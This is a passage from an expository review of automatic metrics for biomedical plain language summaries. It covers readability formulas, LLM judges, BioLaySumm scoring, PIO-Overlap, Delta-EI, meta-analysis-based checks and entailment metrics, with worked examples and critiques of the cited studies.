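BERTScore is more sensitive to word order than ROUGE, but a fluent summary can still differ a lot from its reference. On the Cochrane summaries that Wang and colleagues studied, neither metric correlated with fluency ratings.

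A similarity score can reward ease of reading only if the reference is easy to read. If the reference uses "perinatal mortality" and the summary uses "deaths of babies around the time of birth", the summary loses points for the change that helps a lay reader most. A plain language reference would reduce this problem, but the summary would still have to use the same plain words to score well.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

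Researchers therefore usually measure readability separately, with formulas that need no reference. The most popular is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Longer sentences and longer words both raise the grade. Here it is for two sentences about acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), counting "ARDS" as one syllable:

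| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug cut the risk of death in patients with ARDS. | 12 | 13 | 1.9 |
| The new drug cut the risk of death in patients with ARDS, a very serious lung disease. | 17 | 22 | 6.3 |

The first version's grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 13/12 − 15.59, or 1.9, which would make the sentence suitable for a child of about seven. Few adults outside medicine know what ARDS is. Explaining it raises the grade by more than four, and writing out its full name as well raises it to 11.1. The formula therefore gives the best score to the version a lay reader is least likely to understand.

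It also ignores word order, as ROUGE-1 does. Any scrambled version of the first sentence has 12 words and 13 syllables, so its grade is also 1.9.

The formula can reward only shortness, but it still has some use because keeping sentences short is sensible advice. If the writer moves the explanation into its own sentence ("ARDS is a very serious lung disease"), the grade is only 3.0.

Two other common formulas are Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall. Coleman-Liau also uses word and sentence length, but it counts letters instead of syllables, which are harder for a program to count. Dale-Chall counts words that are not on a list of familiar ones. This is closer to what makes a medical text hard, although a word the writer has just explained still counts as unfamiliar.

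### What readers think of the formulas

Until recently, nobody had checked these formulas against readers' opinions of plain language summaries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) first surveyed how researchers measure readability. Among the 18 relevant papers they found from 2013 to 2025, Flesch-Kincaid was the most common measure, and only four used a language model as a judge.

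Cachola and colleagues then took an existing set of 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers from various fields, some written by experts and the others by GPT-3. Readers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with scores from eight formulas and five language models. In the table, a positive number always means that the metric and the readers tended to agree about which summaries were easier.

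| Metric or model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Spache | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.43 |
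| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Every language model did better than every formula, and the most popular formula was one of the weaker ones. Model size seemed to matter little. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest Pearson correlation, but Mistral, about a tenth of its size, had the highest τ. The models were prompted to give a rating from 1 (needs expert background knowledge) to 5 (readable to the general population), using their own judgement instead of a readability formula.

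One expert-written summary described a device that detects ARDS from chemicals in a patient's breath. Readers gave the summary an average of 4.05 out of 5, and all five models gave it 4 or 4.5. Six of the eight formulas put it at college level or above, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9. The summary uses long terms but explains them, describing ARDS as "a very serious lung disease", and it also explains why the scientists wanted a new test. Dale-Chall, which had the best correlation of all the formulas, gave the text a higher reading level than Flesch-Kincaid did, placing it at the level of college graduates.

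Cachola and colleagues give two reasons for the formulas' poor results. First, most of the formulas come from education, where "readable" means that the vocabulary and sentences suit a certain school year, while a plain language summary is meant to give a non-expert adult an overall understanding of the research. Second, counting syllables is a crude way to measure readability even by the educational definition.

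The choice of metric also changes which collections of summaries look easy. Cachola and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate ten collections and compared the results with Flesch-Kincaid. These are four of them:

| Collection | Llama's rating (5 is easiest) | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of science for children | 4.40 | 8.4 |
| Cochrane plain language summaries | 3.49 | 14.1 |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 1.99 | 14.1 |
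| Abstracts of computer science papers | 1.31 | 11.5 |

By the formula, Cochrane's plain language summaries are no easier than ordinary medical abstracts and harder than abstracts written for computer scientists. Acronyms partly explain this. One medical abstract, about a bile acid it calls GCDC, got a grade of 10 from the formula but 1 out of 5 from Llama. It also has one-word headings such as "Introduction", which lower the average sentence length if a program counts them as sentences. Nobody had rated these collections for reading ease, so Llama's ratings don't prove the formula wrong, but Llama's order is much more plausible in this case.

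The 60 rated summaries are weak evidence for ranking the metrics. At that sample size, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid, 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall and 0.36 to 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. The true intervals are probably wider, because several summaries concern the same paper. Cachola and colleagues also tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on these same summaries, which slightly inflates the models' results. The dataset, the only one of its kind they knew of, covers summaries of single papers, some written by a model that is now very old. The ratings also measure how easy a text feels to read, not whether the reader understood it.

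They advise against using Flesch-Kincaid for plain language summaries and recommend combining Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau with language models. The case against Flesch-Kincaid seems strong even with so little data, because the ARDS sentences show why it fails. The preference for Coleman-Liau is more doubtful, since that formula also measures only word and sentence length, and its better correlation could be due to chance.

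### Making a text worse on purpose

*APPLS* (Guo, August and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics for plain language summaries by planting errors in the summaries. Each alteration damages one quality. For example, deleting sentences makes a summary less informative, putting technical sentences back makes it less simple, reordering sentences makes it less coherent, and swapping a number or negating a claim makes it less faithful. If a metric measures a quality, its score should fall as the damage to that quality increases. Guo and colleagues found that some metrics responded to some kinds of damage but none responded properly to all four, and they recommended using several metrics together.

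Their results favour SARI, a metric from text simplification research, for measuring simplicity. SARI compares a rewritten text with the original and a set of human-written references, and gives credit for adding, keeping and deleting the same words as the human writers did.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluation contests, has a track in which systems rewrite biomedical abstracts in plain language, sentence by sentence. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that metrics based on n-grams mostly correlated poorly with manual judgements of both simplicity and accuracy. SARI and SAMSA, the two designed for text simplification, had the worst correlations, even though the organisers had four human rewrites of every sentence to use as references.

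Both results can be right. Putting a technical sentence back into a plain summary makes it match the original again, which SARI penalizes. The TREC systems all tried to simplify the text, so SARI scores had to separate good simplifications from mediocre ones, and four references cover only a few of the many ways to simplify a sentence. The TREC result matters more for choosing between real systems.

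### Averaging readability with everything else

BioLaySumm, a yearly contest in writing lay summaries of biomedical papers, combines readability with other qualities in a single score. Its papers come from the PLOS journals, where authors write the reference summaries, and from eLife, where editors write them. Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task on the Lay Summarization*, report that 53 teams took part that year. The organisers measured three criteria:

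- relevance, with three versions of ROUGE and BERTScore
- readability, with Flesch-Kincaid, Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of simplified text
- factuality, with AlignScore and SummaC, two models that check a summary against the paper

These metrics have different ranges, so the organisers first rescale each one:

rescaled score = (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

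The lowest and highest scores come from the competing systems. For the three grade-level formulas, where lower is better, they subtract the result from 1. They then average the metrics within each criterion, average the three criteria, and rank the systems by this final score. Flesch-Kincaid therefore makes up a twelfth of the final score.

Rescaling scores by the best and worst values gives a single bad system a lot of influence. In 2024, the last-place team had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 36.3, while no other team was above 18. The best grade, 10.5, became 1.00 and a grade of 15.7 became 0.80. Without the outlier, 15.7 would have become 0.30. The outlier therefore reduced the effect of a five-grade difference from 0.7 points to 0.2, and Flesch-Kincaid hardly affected the order of the other 52 teams.

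The average also hides opposite strengths. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, give the separate metrics for the next edition. Applying the formula to them gives these scores for the systems in fifth and sixth place:

| System | Relevance | Readability | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetninOZU | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
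| MIRAGES | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

In a contest for lay summaries, MetninOZU had the best score of all 16 entries on both factuality metrics and the worst on Coleman-Liau, a readability measure. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 16.5, which is postgraduate level. MIRAGES produced much easier text that agreed less well with the papers. The two have almost the same average score, but the difference between them would matter a lot to a hospital that wanted leaflets for patients.

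The criteria also conflict. Metrics that check a summary against its source favour copied sentences, and they can penalize a helpful definition because it isn't in the paper. The relevance metrics reward similarity to reference summaries, which are not always easy to read. Llama rated the PLOS lay summaries 2.06 out of 5, about the same as ordinary medical abstracts, and Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the PLOS summaries as plain language.

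In 2023, the organisers ranked the systems on each criterion and added up the ranks. This prevents an outlier from compressing the other scores into a narrow range, but it ignores how large the gaps between systems are. They switched to averaging the criteria in 2024 and kept that method in 2025. The 2025 edition added BLEU and METEOR to relevance, but relevance still counted for a third of the overall score, so the main effect was to reduce ROUGE's share of that third. A new track on radiology reports replaced factuality with two clinical measures and averaged the criteria in the same way.

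Researchers have also used this kind of score outside the contest. In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a model needs the whole paper to write a lay summary or only the abstract. They rescale 11 metrics in the same way, including Flesch-Kincaid, and take the plain average. Their results clearly show another weakness, which is that a system's score depends on the other systems in the comparison. Two small models, MobileLLM-Pro and Qwen, each summarised eLife abstracts after seeing three examples. MobileLLM-Pro scored higher than Qwen (0.659 to 0.637) in a comparison that included models with extra training, but Qwen scored higher (0.744 to 0.659) in a comparison of models without it. The summaries and all 11 underlying scores were the same both times. Only the other systems had changed, which changed the highest and lowest values used for rescaling.

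Evgin and colleagues conclude that working from abstracts gives better summaries overall. But on eLife, the Qwen model trained on full papers scored far higher than the one trained on abstracts on two of the three factuality metrics (e.g. 0.99 against 0.67 on SummaC). Its average score was still lower, mostly because its text was harder to read, and how much that matters depends on who the summary is for.

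### Does the summary answer the reader's question?

Even a readable and accurate summary can leave out what a particular reader wanted to know. A family doctor who looks up a vaccine trial may want to know what to tell patients, while a researcher may want the methods and statistics. Cachola, Dredze and colleagues studied this problem in *Information Satisfaction*, their term for how well a summary meets the need that brought the reader to it.

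In one study, 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, described their backgrounds and typed in a total of 140 questions from their own work. For each question, a program retrieved ten abstracts, and two models each wrote two summaries, one with the reader's background in the prompt and one without. The person who had asked the question then picked winners in a small knockout tournament. Most evaluations instead use hired raters, who have to guess what someone else might need.

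Tailoring summaries to the reader's background helped DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger model. Readers preferred its personalised summaries to its generic ones by odds of 1.86 to 1 (confidence interval 1.01 to 3.42), so the benefit could be very small. Personalised summaries by Llama 3.3 70B did worse.

The metrics barely predicted these choices. SummaQA did best, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17. It generates questions from the source and tests whether a program can answer them from the summary, so it is the metric most similar to the readers' task. BERTScore's alpha was −0.03. Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose scores had the highest correlation with readers' ratings of ease, had alphas from −0.18 to 0.05.

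Llama's poor result may be partly due to the study's design. It was judging its own summaries against DeepSeek's, and readers chose DeepSeek's in 73% of direct first-round contests, so any bias toward its own writing would have pushed its agreement below chance. The other judge, Prometheus, has only 7 billion parameters. Much stronger judges now exist and might do better. Each question also had only one reader, so we can't tell how consistently people would make the same choice twice, and thus how high a perfect metric could score.

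The researchers also altered summaries as in *APPLS*, using 50 documents from each of four collections. ROUGE fell reliably when they added sentences from unrelated papers, which is the easiest fault to detect. ROUGE and BERTScore also fell when a model made the text longer or shorter without changing its content, although a measure of content should have stayed about the same. ROUGE tended to fall as the researchers rebuilt a summary sentence by sentence, which is hard to explain. If the complete summary was the reference, ROUGE's F score must rise with every sentence, because precision stays at 1 while recall grows. In that case, the drop may come from how they averaged over summaries of different lengths.

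In another test, a model rewrote each summary for an undergraduate, a journalist or an expert. The researchers expected scores to fall, but most metrics responded weakly or not at all, and several of Prometheus's ratings rose. This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it appears, because the researchers measured the response as a rank correlation across audiences that have no natural order, and because a version for undergraduates might be better for many readers.

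The researchers had designed two metrics for this purpose. Persona precision splits a summary into small pieces of information and uses a language model to judge what share of them is relevant to the reader. Persona recall has the model list what such a reader would need, then checks how much of the list the summary covers. Both metrics agreed with the readers slightly less often than chance, with alphas between −0.15 and −0.09. The researchers' explanation is that the model's estimate of a reader's needs may differ from the reader's own view, and that both metrics give every piece equal weight. Someone reading about steroids before a premature birth may care far more about the baby's survival than all the other outcomes together, and may already know half of what the summary contains.

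## Metrics built around populations, treatments and effects

Whether an evidence summary is right depends mostly on its PIO elements and effect direction. ROUGE, BERTScore and the readability formulas give these parts no special weight. A small group of metrics, mostly from the Cochrane and MS^2 dataset teams, uses trained models to find these parts and compares only them.

### Matching the PIO elements

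Wang and colleagues proposed PIO-Overlap in their 2023 study of Cochrane summaries. It works in three steps:

1. A language model called BioLinkBERT marks the words or phrases (spans) that name a population, an intervention or an outcome, both in the reference and in the generated summary. It learned to do this from EBM-NLP, a collection of trial abstracts in which people had tagged such spans.
2. A program looks for matches. Two spans match if they have the same label and one contains the other.
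3. The program divides the number of matches by the number of spans in the reference.

The reference "metformin reduced blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes" has three spans: an intervention ("metformin"), an outcome ("blood glucose") and a population ("women with gestational diabetes"). If the model tags everything correctly, four possible summaries score as follows:

| Summary | Matching spans | PIO-Overlap |
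|---|---|---|
| metformin *increased* blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes | 3 | 1.00 |
| metformin reduced blood glucose in women | 3 | 1.00 |
| *insulin* reduced blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes | 2 | 0.67 |
| pregnant patients whose diabetes began in pregnancy had lower sugar levels on metformin | 1 | 0.33 |

Naming the wrong drug lowers the score by a third, compared with a ninth on ROUGE-1. Reversing the effect doesn't change the score, because "reduced" isn't part of any span. The second summary also gets full marks, even though it omits gestational diabetes, because "women" lies inside the longer span. The true paraphrase again scores lowest, since "sugar levels" neither contains "blood glucose" nor lies inside it. A summary can also add any number of invented outcomes without lowering its score, because the formula divides only by the number of spans in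 the reference.

Even so, PIO-Overlap did much better than the other metrics at what it was designed to measure. On single summaries, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.358 with human ratings of whether the PIO elements matched. That accounts for only about 13% of the variation, but the raters often disagreed about populations and outcomes, so even a perfect metric would have fallen well short of 1. The correlation with effect direction was 0.033, as the metformin example would suggest.

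PIO-Overlap also ranked the six systems almost exactly as the human PIO ratings did. The Spearman correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.94, which is significant even with six systems. This is one of dozens of such comparisons in the study, but the result for single summaries makes it more believable. The correlation with people's overall choices between summaries is 0.49.

### One embedding per summary

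Wang and colleagues tested three other metrics alongside it. Each turns a whole summary into a single embedding and takes its cosine similarity with the embedding of the reference, whereas BERTScore compares the texts token by token. All three use Sentence-BERT, a method of training models to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. They differ in their training data:

| Metric | Training data | Correlation with PIO | Correlation with direction |
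|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | sentence pairs, labelled for whether one implies or contradicts the other | 0.053 | −0.011 |
| STS | the same pairs, plus pairs rated for similarity | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| ClaimVer | search queries with matching passages, plus scientific claims with evidence for or against them | 0.142 | −0.017 |

This training data includes many contradictions, but the metrics can still miss a reversed effect because they only measure how similar two embeddings are, not whether one text contradicts the other. Two summaries that report opposite results for the same drug still share a topic and most of their content. The three metrics also ranked the six systems in the same order, with SciSpace first, although people had ranked it last.

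### From findings-JSD to Delta-EI

In 2020, Wallace and colleagues proposed findings-JSD, an automatic check of effects. They trained it on Evidence Inference, a collection of trial reports in which annotators had marked the passages containing results and labelled each result as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. One model finds the sentence in a summary that contains the main finding, and a second estimates the probability of each label. The metric then compares the probabilities for the generated summary with those for the reference.

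Wallace and colleagues merged "increase" and "decrease" into a single label, "significant difference". The metric can therefore detect when only one of two summaries reports an effect, but not when they report opposite effects.

Findings-JSD still did better than ROUGE-L on the 500 rated summaries. Summaries with more disagreement on findings-JSD tended to get lower factual ratings, and the association was statistically significant, but it explained only 5% of the variation in the ratings. The metric also did not detect the improvement that the doctor saw when the researchers tagged the key elements of the abstracts (p = 0.40).

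Delta-EI, DeYoung and colleagues' adaptation of the metric for MS^2, keeps the two directions separate. It pairs every intervention in a review with every outcome, which gives about 18 pairs per review. For each pair, the classifier picks the most relevant sentence in a text and gives the probabilities that the intervention increases, doesn't change or decreases the outcome.

Suppose that for metformin and blood glucose, in that order, the classifier gives the reference the probabilities *P* = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the generated summary *Q* = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The reference probably reports a decrease, and the summary probably reports an increase. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are by comparing each with their average, *M*:

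JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *M* is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(1) + 0.7 × log₂(1.75), or −0.2 + 0 + 0.565, which is 0.365. The second sum has the same terms in reverse order, so the divergence is 0.365 bits. It would be 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the classifier were certain of a different label for each text.

With its two labels, findings-JSD would not detect this reversal. Both texts have a probability of 0.8 for "significant difference" and 0.2 for "no significant difference", so the divergence is 0.

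### What Delta-EI compares with what

Descriptions of Delta-EI differ, partly because the MS^2 paper is inconsistent. One sentence gives the aim as measuring agreement between the input studies and the generated summary. But the definition takes *P* from the reference summary and *Q* from the generated one, and DeYoung and colleagues interpret their results in line with that definition. The score therefore doesn't use the input studies, and it depends on the reference summary just as ROUGE does.

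The paper also calls the score an average over all the pairs, but its formula shows a sum. Only an average fits the accompanying example, where the classifier is always certain and the score is 0 if the two texts agree on every pair, 0.42 if they agree on half and 0.83 if they agree on none.

The figure of 0.83 also shows that DeYoung and colleagues defined Delta-EI as the average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) across pairs, using natural logarithms. When a pair's two labels are certain and different, the divergence is 1 bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms, and the square root of 0.693 is 0.83. On this scale, the metformin pair scores 0.50. If the texts agreed perfectly on the other 17 pairs, the reversal would raise the review's Delta-EI by only 0.03.

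Wang and colleagues describe Delta-EI as a sum of divergences that also involves the inputs. They report that scores for single summaries cluster around 0 and 1, but the scale in the MS^2 paper only goes up to 0.83, so their program may have used a different logarithm base. Comparing Delta-EI scores between papers is therefore risky.

### Why Delta-EI missed wrong directions

Delta-EI had a correlation of only −0.060 with human ratings of whether the direction matched. A negative correlation is expected, since a low Delta-EI means agreement, but this one is too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues found that summaries with the right direction tended to have slightly lower scores, and they call the metric promising but noisy.

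Much of the noise probably comes from the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues warn that errors build up as the program tags the spans, pairs them and predicts a direction. The classifier also has to choose one of its three labels for every pair, even if the summary never mentions the outcome. The human raters judged only the main intervention and outcome.

There is also no label for missing evidence. According to one MS^2 review on vitamin B12 tablets for older people, the effect on severe neurological symptoms "has not yet been adequately documented". The classifier labelled this sentence "no change", the label it would also give to a large trial that found no effect.

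Generated summaries often get the main effect wrong. DeYoung and colleagues had people label the main effect in generated and reference summaries, with an extra option for insufficient evidence. The labels matched in 67 of 133 cases. (Xie and colleagues cite 54% for generated summaries, but in the MS^2 paper that figure is the share of labels for individual studies that match the review.) The reference reported insufficient evidence in 39 cases, and the generated summary claimed a positive effect in 19 of them.

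When most scores are near 0 or 1, Delta-EI works almost like a yes-or-no answer, and one wrong label can move a summary from one end of the scale to the other. The scores stay bunched even though averaging over many pairs should spread them out. This suggests that the classifier often bases its labels for most of the pairs on the same sentence, which could easily happen in a summary of two or three sentences.

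Averaging over hundreds of reviews doesn't fix Delta-EI's problems either. Among the six systems that people rated, the BART baseline had the best Delta-EI on the leaderboard but the worst on the sample that Wang and colleagues used. The metric's correlation with the human ranking for direction is −0.26 on the sample and −0.77 with the leaderboard's ranks, so systems with better scores tended to be worse at getting the direction right. Wang and colleagues were optimistic partly because the metric correlated positively with people's overall choices, but that correlation is only 0.37 on the sample and is −0.49 with the leaderboard's ranks.

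Stock phrases may explain the leaderboard result. The three systems with the best Delta-EI are also the three that used a stock phrase about insufficient evidence in more than half of their summaries. The classifier probably labels such phrases "no change", which is also the most common label for expert-written reviews (57% in MS^2). A system could then score well by reporting insufficient evidence whatever the trials found. With six systems this is only a guess, but scoring the same stock sentence as the summary of every review would be an easy test.

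### Checking a summary against the meta-analysis

A Cochrane review usually includes a meta-analysis, and its summary should agree with the pooled result. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024) judged generated summaries against this result instead of the reviewers' wording. Their dataset has about 2,600 Cochrane reviews of 16,500 trials. The RobotReviewer classifier predicts whether each generated summary reports a significant effect, and the prediction counts as correct if it agrees with the meta-analysis (significant if p < 0.05).

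To test how well the classifier works on good texts, they also ran it on the experts' own summaries, where it agreed with the meta-analysis 68.6% of the time. That is no better than always answering "not significant", which would be right 65% to 69% of the time because only 31% to 35% of the reviews in the development and test sets had a significant effect.

The macro-averaged F1 score is more informative because it calculates F for each of the two answers separately and then averages them. Always answering "not significant" would score about 0.40. These are some of the results:

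| Writer | Macro F1 | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.273 |
| Human experts | 0.577 | 0.686 | – |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.714 | 0.212 |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.644 | 0.253 |
| LED | 0.490 | 0.631 | 0.259 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.487 | 0.608 | 0.268 |
| PlanSum | 0.414 | 0.683 | 0.177 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the experts, but this reflects the classifier's behaviour more than the quality of GPT-4's summaries. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well because it opened its summaries with strong, direct statements about whether the treatment works, whereas experts hedge more. In a review of drugs for migraine in children, the experts had only two small trials of ibuprofen, rated the evidence as low quality and wrote that the drug "appears to improve pain freedom". The pooled effect was significant, but RobotReviewer labelled the sentence as reporting no significant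 difference. A test that counts this as an error gives higher scores to summaries that leave out the caution the evidence calls for.

ROUGE would have been a poor guide here too. Flan-T5-XL had the third-highest ROUGE-1 of the 14 models but one of the lowest F1 scores.

The researchers ran the same test on film reviews, where the measuring tool works much better. The website Rotten Tomatoes publishes a short consensus for each film and the percentage of critics who liked it. The tool, a model, estimated how positive each text was. Its estimates had a correlation with the critics' percentage of 0.836 for the human-written consensuses, 0.900 for GPT-4's versions, and between 0.439 and 0.788 for the other models' versions. Yet GPT-4 had one of the lowest ROUGE-1 scores (0.166, compared with 0.262 for the best model), probably in part because its texts were about four times as long as the human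 ones.

### Shuffling and removing studies

A model's conclusion shouldn't depend on the order of the trials in its input. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the trials in each review 100 times, had the models write a new summary each time, and counted how often the summaries reported a significant effect. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on only ten orders for each of 100 inputs. They measured consistency as entropy, which is 0 if all the summaries report the same result, 0.47 bits if they split 90 to 10, and 1 bit if they split evenly.

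Many of the models changed their conclusions when only the order changed. GPT-4 and PlanSum were steadier than the others, but PlanSum's steadiness means little because its accuracy of 0.683 and F1 of 0.414 are about what a system would get by almost always reporting no significant effect. Some of the changes in other models may be false alarms, since RobotReviewer can assign a different label when the wording changes slightly but the meaning stays the same.

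Removing trials should sometimes change a review's conclusion. The researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to make a significant pooled effect non-significant, or the reverse. The F1 score fell for 10 of the 14 models, including GPT-4, whose score fell from 0.628 to 0.511. With film reviews, the researchers removed positive or negative reviews in steps of 10%. The models' summaries changed less than they should have, and their tone shifted much only after a large change in the reviews.

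DeYoung and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the lower scores. The models may have memorised the original conclusions during training, or removing the strongest trials may make the task harder. Memorisation would be a serious problem for any benchmark built on published reviews, because a model could score well by recalling the conclusion without weighing the trials. Removing trials is a good way to test for this, since nobody has published a conclusion for the altered set.

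This kind of test deserves wider use because scoring summaries of the altered evidence takes only a new meta-analysis, not an expert-written reference, and a program can calculate the meta-analysis in moments. The models in the study are now old, but the same procedure would work on current ones, ideally with a much better classifier.

### Choosing among several drafts

The researchers also proposed a way to improve summaries. The model writes five drafts, using a search method that penalises drafts for resembling one another. RobotReviewer labels each trial as showing a significant effect or not, and the majority label becomes the expected conclusion. The program returns the most probable draft with that label, or nothing if no draft has it.

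For film reviews, the method raised PRIMERA's correlation with the critics' percentage from 0.780 to 0.880, higher than the correlation for the human-written texts. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tone of the drafts the method selected significantly more often. The pairs came from the fifth of cases with the largest measured differences in tone, so the typical improvement would be smaller.

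For Cochrane reviews, the gains look similar:

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Reviews left without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.490 | 0.625 | 36% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.538 | 0.660 | 36% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.633 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 45% |

But these F1 scores are hard to interpret, because RobotReviewer is used both to choose the drafts and to grade them. Every summary the program returns has the majority label by design, so the F1 score measures how often the majority of trials agrees with the meta-analysis in the reviews where the program returned a summary. The score would be the same even if RobotReviewer had mislabeled every draft. Only human raters could show whether the chosen summaries were more accurate, and the human comparison covered only films.

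Counting trials is also a weak way to predict a pooled result. Ten small trials can each fall short of significance but show a clear effect when pooled, and one large trial can outweigh several small ones. Where the data for a meta-analysis exist, it would be better to calculate the pooled result and choose the draft that agrees with it.

Returning no summary is arguably the most useful part of the method, because a doctor can then read the trials rather than risk acting on a wrong summary. GPT-4 left more reviews without a summary than any other model in this test. Even when the program was given the true result, none of GPT-4's five drafts had the right label in 41% of reviews, perhaps because the drafts were too similar.

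Another option is to let a person decide the direction of the effect. *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that searches for trials and summarises the top five. If the summary gives the wrong overall effect, the user can pick a template with the right one and have the model fill in the details. In one example, the prototype wrote that chloroquine was effective against COVID-19, and the user corrected this by switching templates. The prototype has not been formally tested with users, and a doctor has to know the right answer before choosing a template.

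### Certainty, harms and the size of the effect

According to the 2025 review *Natural Language Processing in Support of Evidence-based Medicine*, an evidence summary should cover all the important outcomes, the certainty of the evidence, and the desirable and undesirable consequences of a treatment. The metrics in this section check only a small part of this content.

None of these metrics measures certainty. "Steroids reduce deaths" and "steroids probably reduce deaths" have the same PIO elements and the same direction of effect. PIO-Overlap's correlation with human ratings of claim strength was 0.050, and Delta-EI's was −0.054.

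They also ignore the size of an effect. A treatment that prevents half of all deaths and one that prevents 2% both get the label "decreases", and both can be significant if the trials are large enough. The test against the meta-analysis doesn't check the direction either, because RobotReviewer's two labels only separate significant effects from the rest, so a summary that claimed steroids significantly increase deaths would pass.

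These metrics treat harms like any other outcome. Delta-EI, for example, gives a wrong direction for deaths the same weight as one for the cost of treatment. The direction labels also don't show whether a change is good or bad, which depends on how the text describes the outcome. In an example from Ramprasad and colleagues, their model summarised trials of semaglutide, an obesity drug, and got the effect right but treated the weight loss as undesirable. "Decreases weight" and "increases weight loss" describe the same result with opposite labels, so a classifier based only on the verb would mark them as contradictory.

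These metrics all use models much weaker than current language models, so replacing those models is an obvious next step. No published study appears to have rebuilt PIO-Overlap or Delta-EI with a current model and repeated the comparison with human ratings. Ramprasad and colleagues reused the older approach in 2023, checking whether generated and reference summaries agreed about significance. Their two models had F1 scores of 51.8 and 52.7 out of 100, too close to justify preferring either on this metric.

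PIO-Overlap would probably be easier to rebuild than Delta-EI, since a current model could recognise that "sugar levels" and "blood glucose" are the same outcome. Effects may be harder, because in *Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2024), language models generally did well at extracting study designs and populations from trial reports but struggled with results. For instance, a reviewer might want the rate of severe side effects from a trial that reports side effects of every grade together. This is weak evidence against a new Delta-EI, since a short summary is easier to read than a full trial report, but it suggests that comparing a summary directly with the trials would be difficult.

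Some researchers have avoided the classifier by asking the model for a label instead of a summary. The test by Polzak and colleagues offers "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" as separate answers, which fixes one of Delta-EI's main faults. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about the main conclusions of Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answer key from the review abstracts, so any mistake it made in reading an abstract carried over into the answer key.

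Such tests are easy to score and leave little doubt about which conclusion the model chose. They measure whether a model can reach the right conclusion, but a model that picks "uncertain effect" from a list may still write "is effective" in a summary. Checking what a doctor would read therefore requires a metric that scores the summary's text.

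## Checking a summary fact by fact

PIO-Overlap and Delta-EI look only at selected parts of a summary. A more general approach is to check whether a trusted text supports each statement in the summary. That text can be the source, an expert review, or something broader such as a medical textbook. The choice matters because a true statement fails the check if the trusted text doesn't mention it.

### Entailment models

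One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Metformin reduced blood glucose in all 40 women" entails "metformin reduced blood glucose in some women" and contradicts "metformin increased blood glucose in all 40 women". It neither entails nor contradicts "metformin is safe in pregnancy". Entailment models learn from large collections of labelled sentence pairs to tell these three cases apart.

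SummaC and AlignScore, which BioLaySumm uses to score factuality, apply this idea to whole summaries. You and Guo (2025), in *PLAINQAFACT*, describe how both work. SummaC runs an entailment model on pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks and extracts claims from the summary, and its model estimates how well each chunk supports each claim. For chunks *i* and *n* claims *j*, the score is:

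score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ support(chunk *i*, claim *j*)

This has the same form as BERTScore's precision, with claims in place of tokens. Its advantage is that one false word can bring a whole claim's score close to 0. If three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, the average is 0.63, so a single reversed finding lowers the score by about a third.

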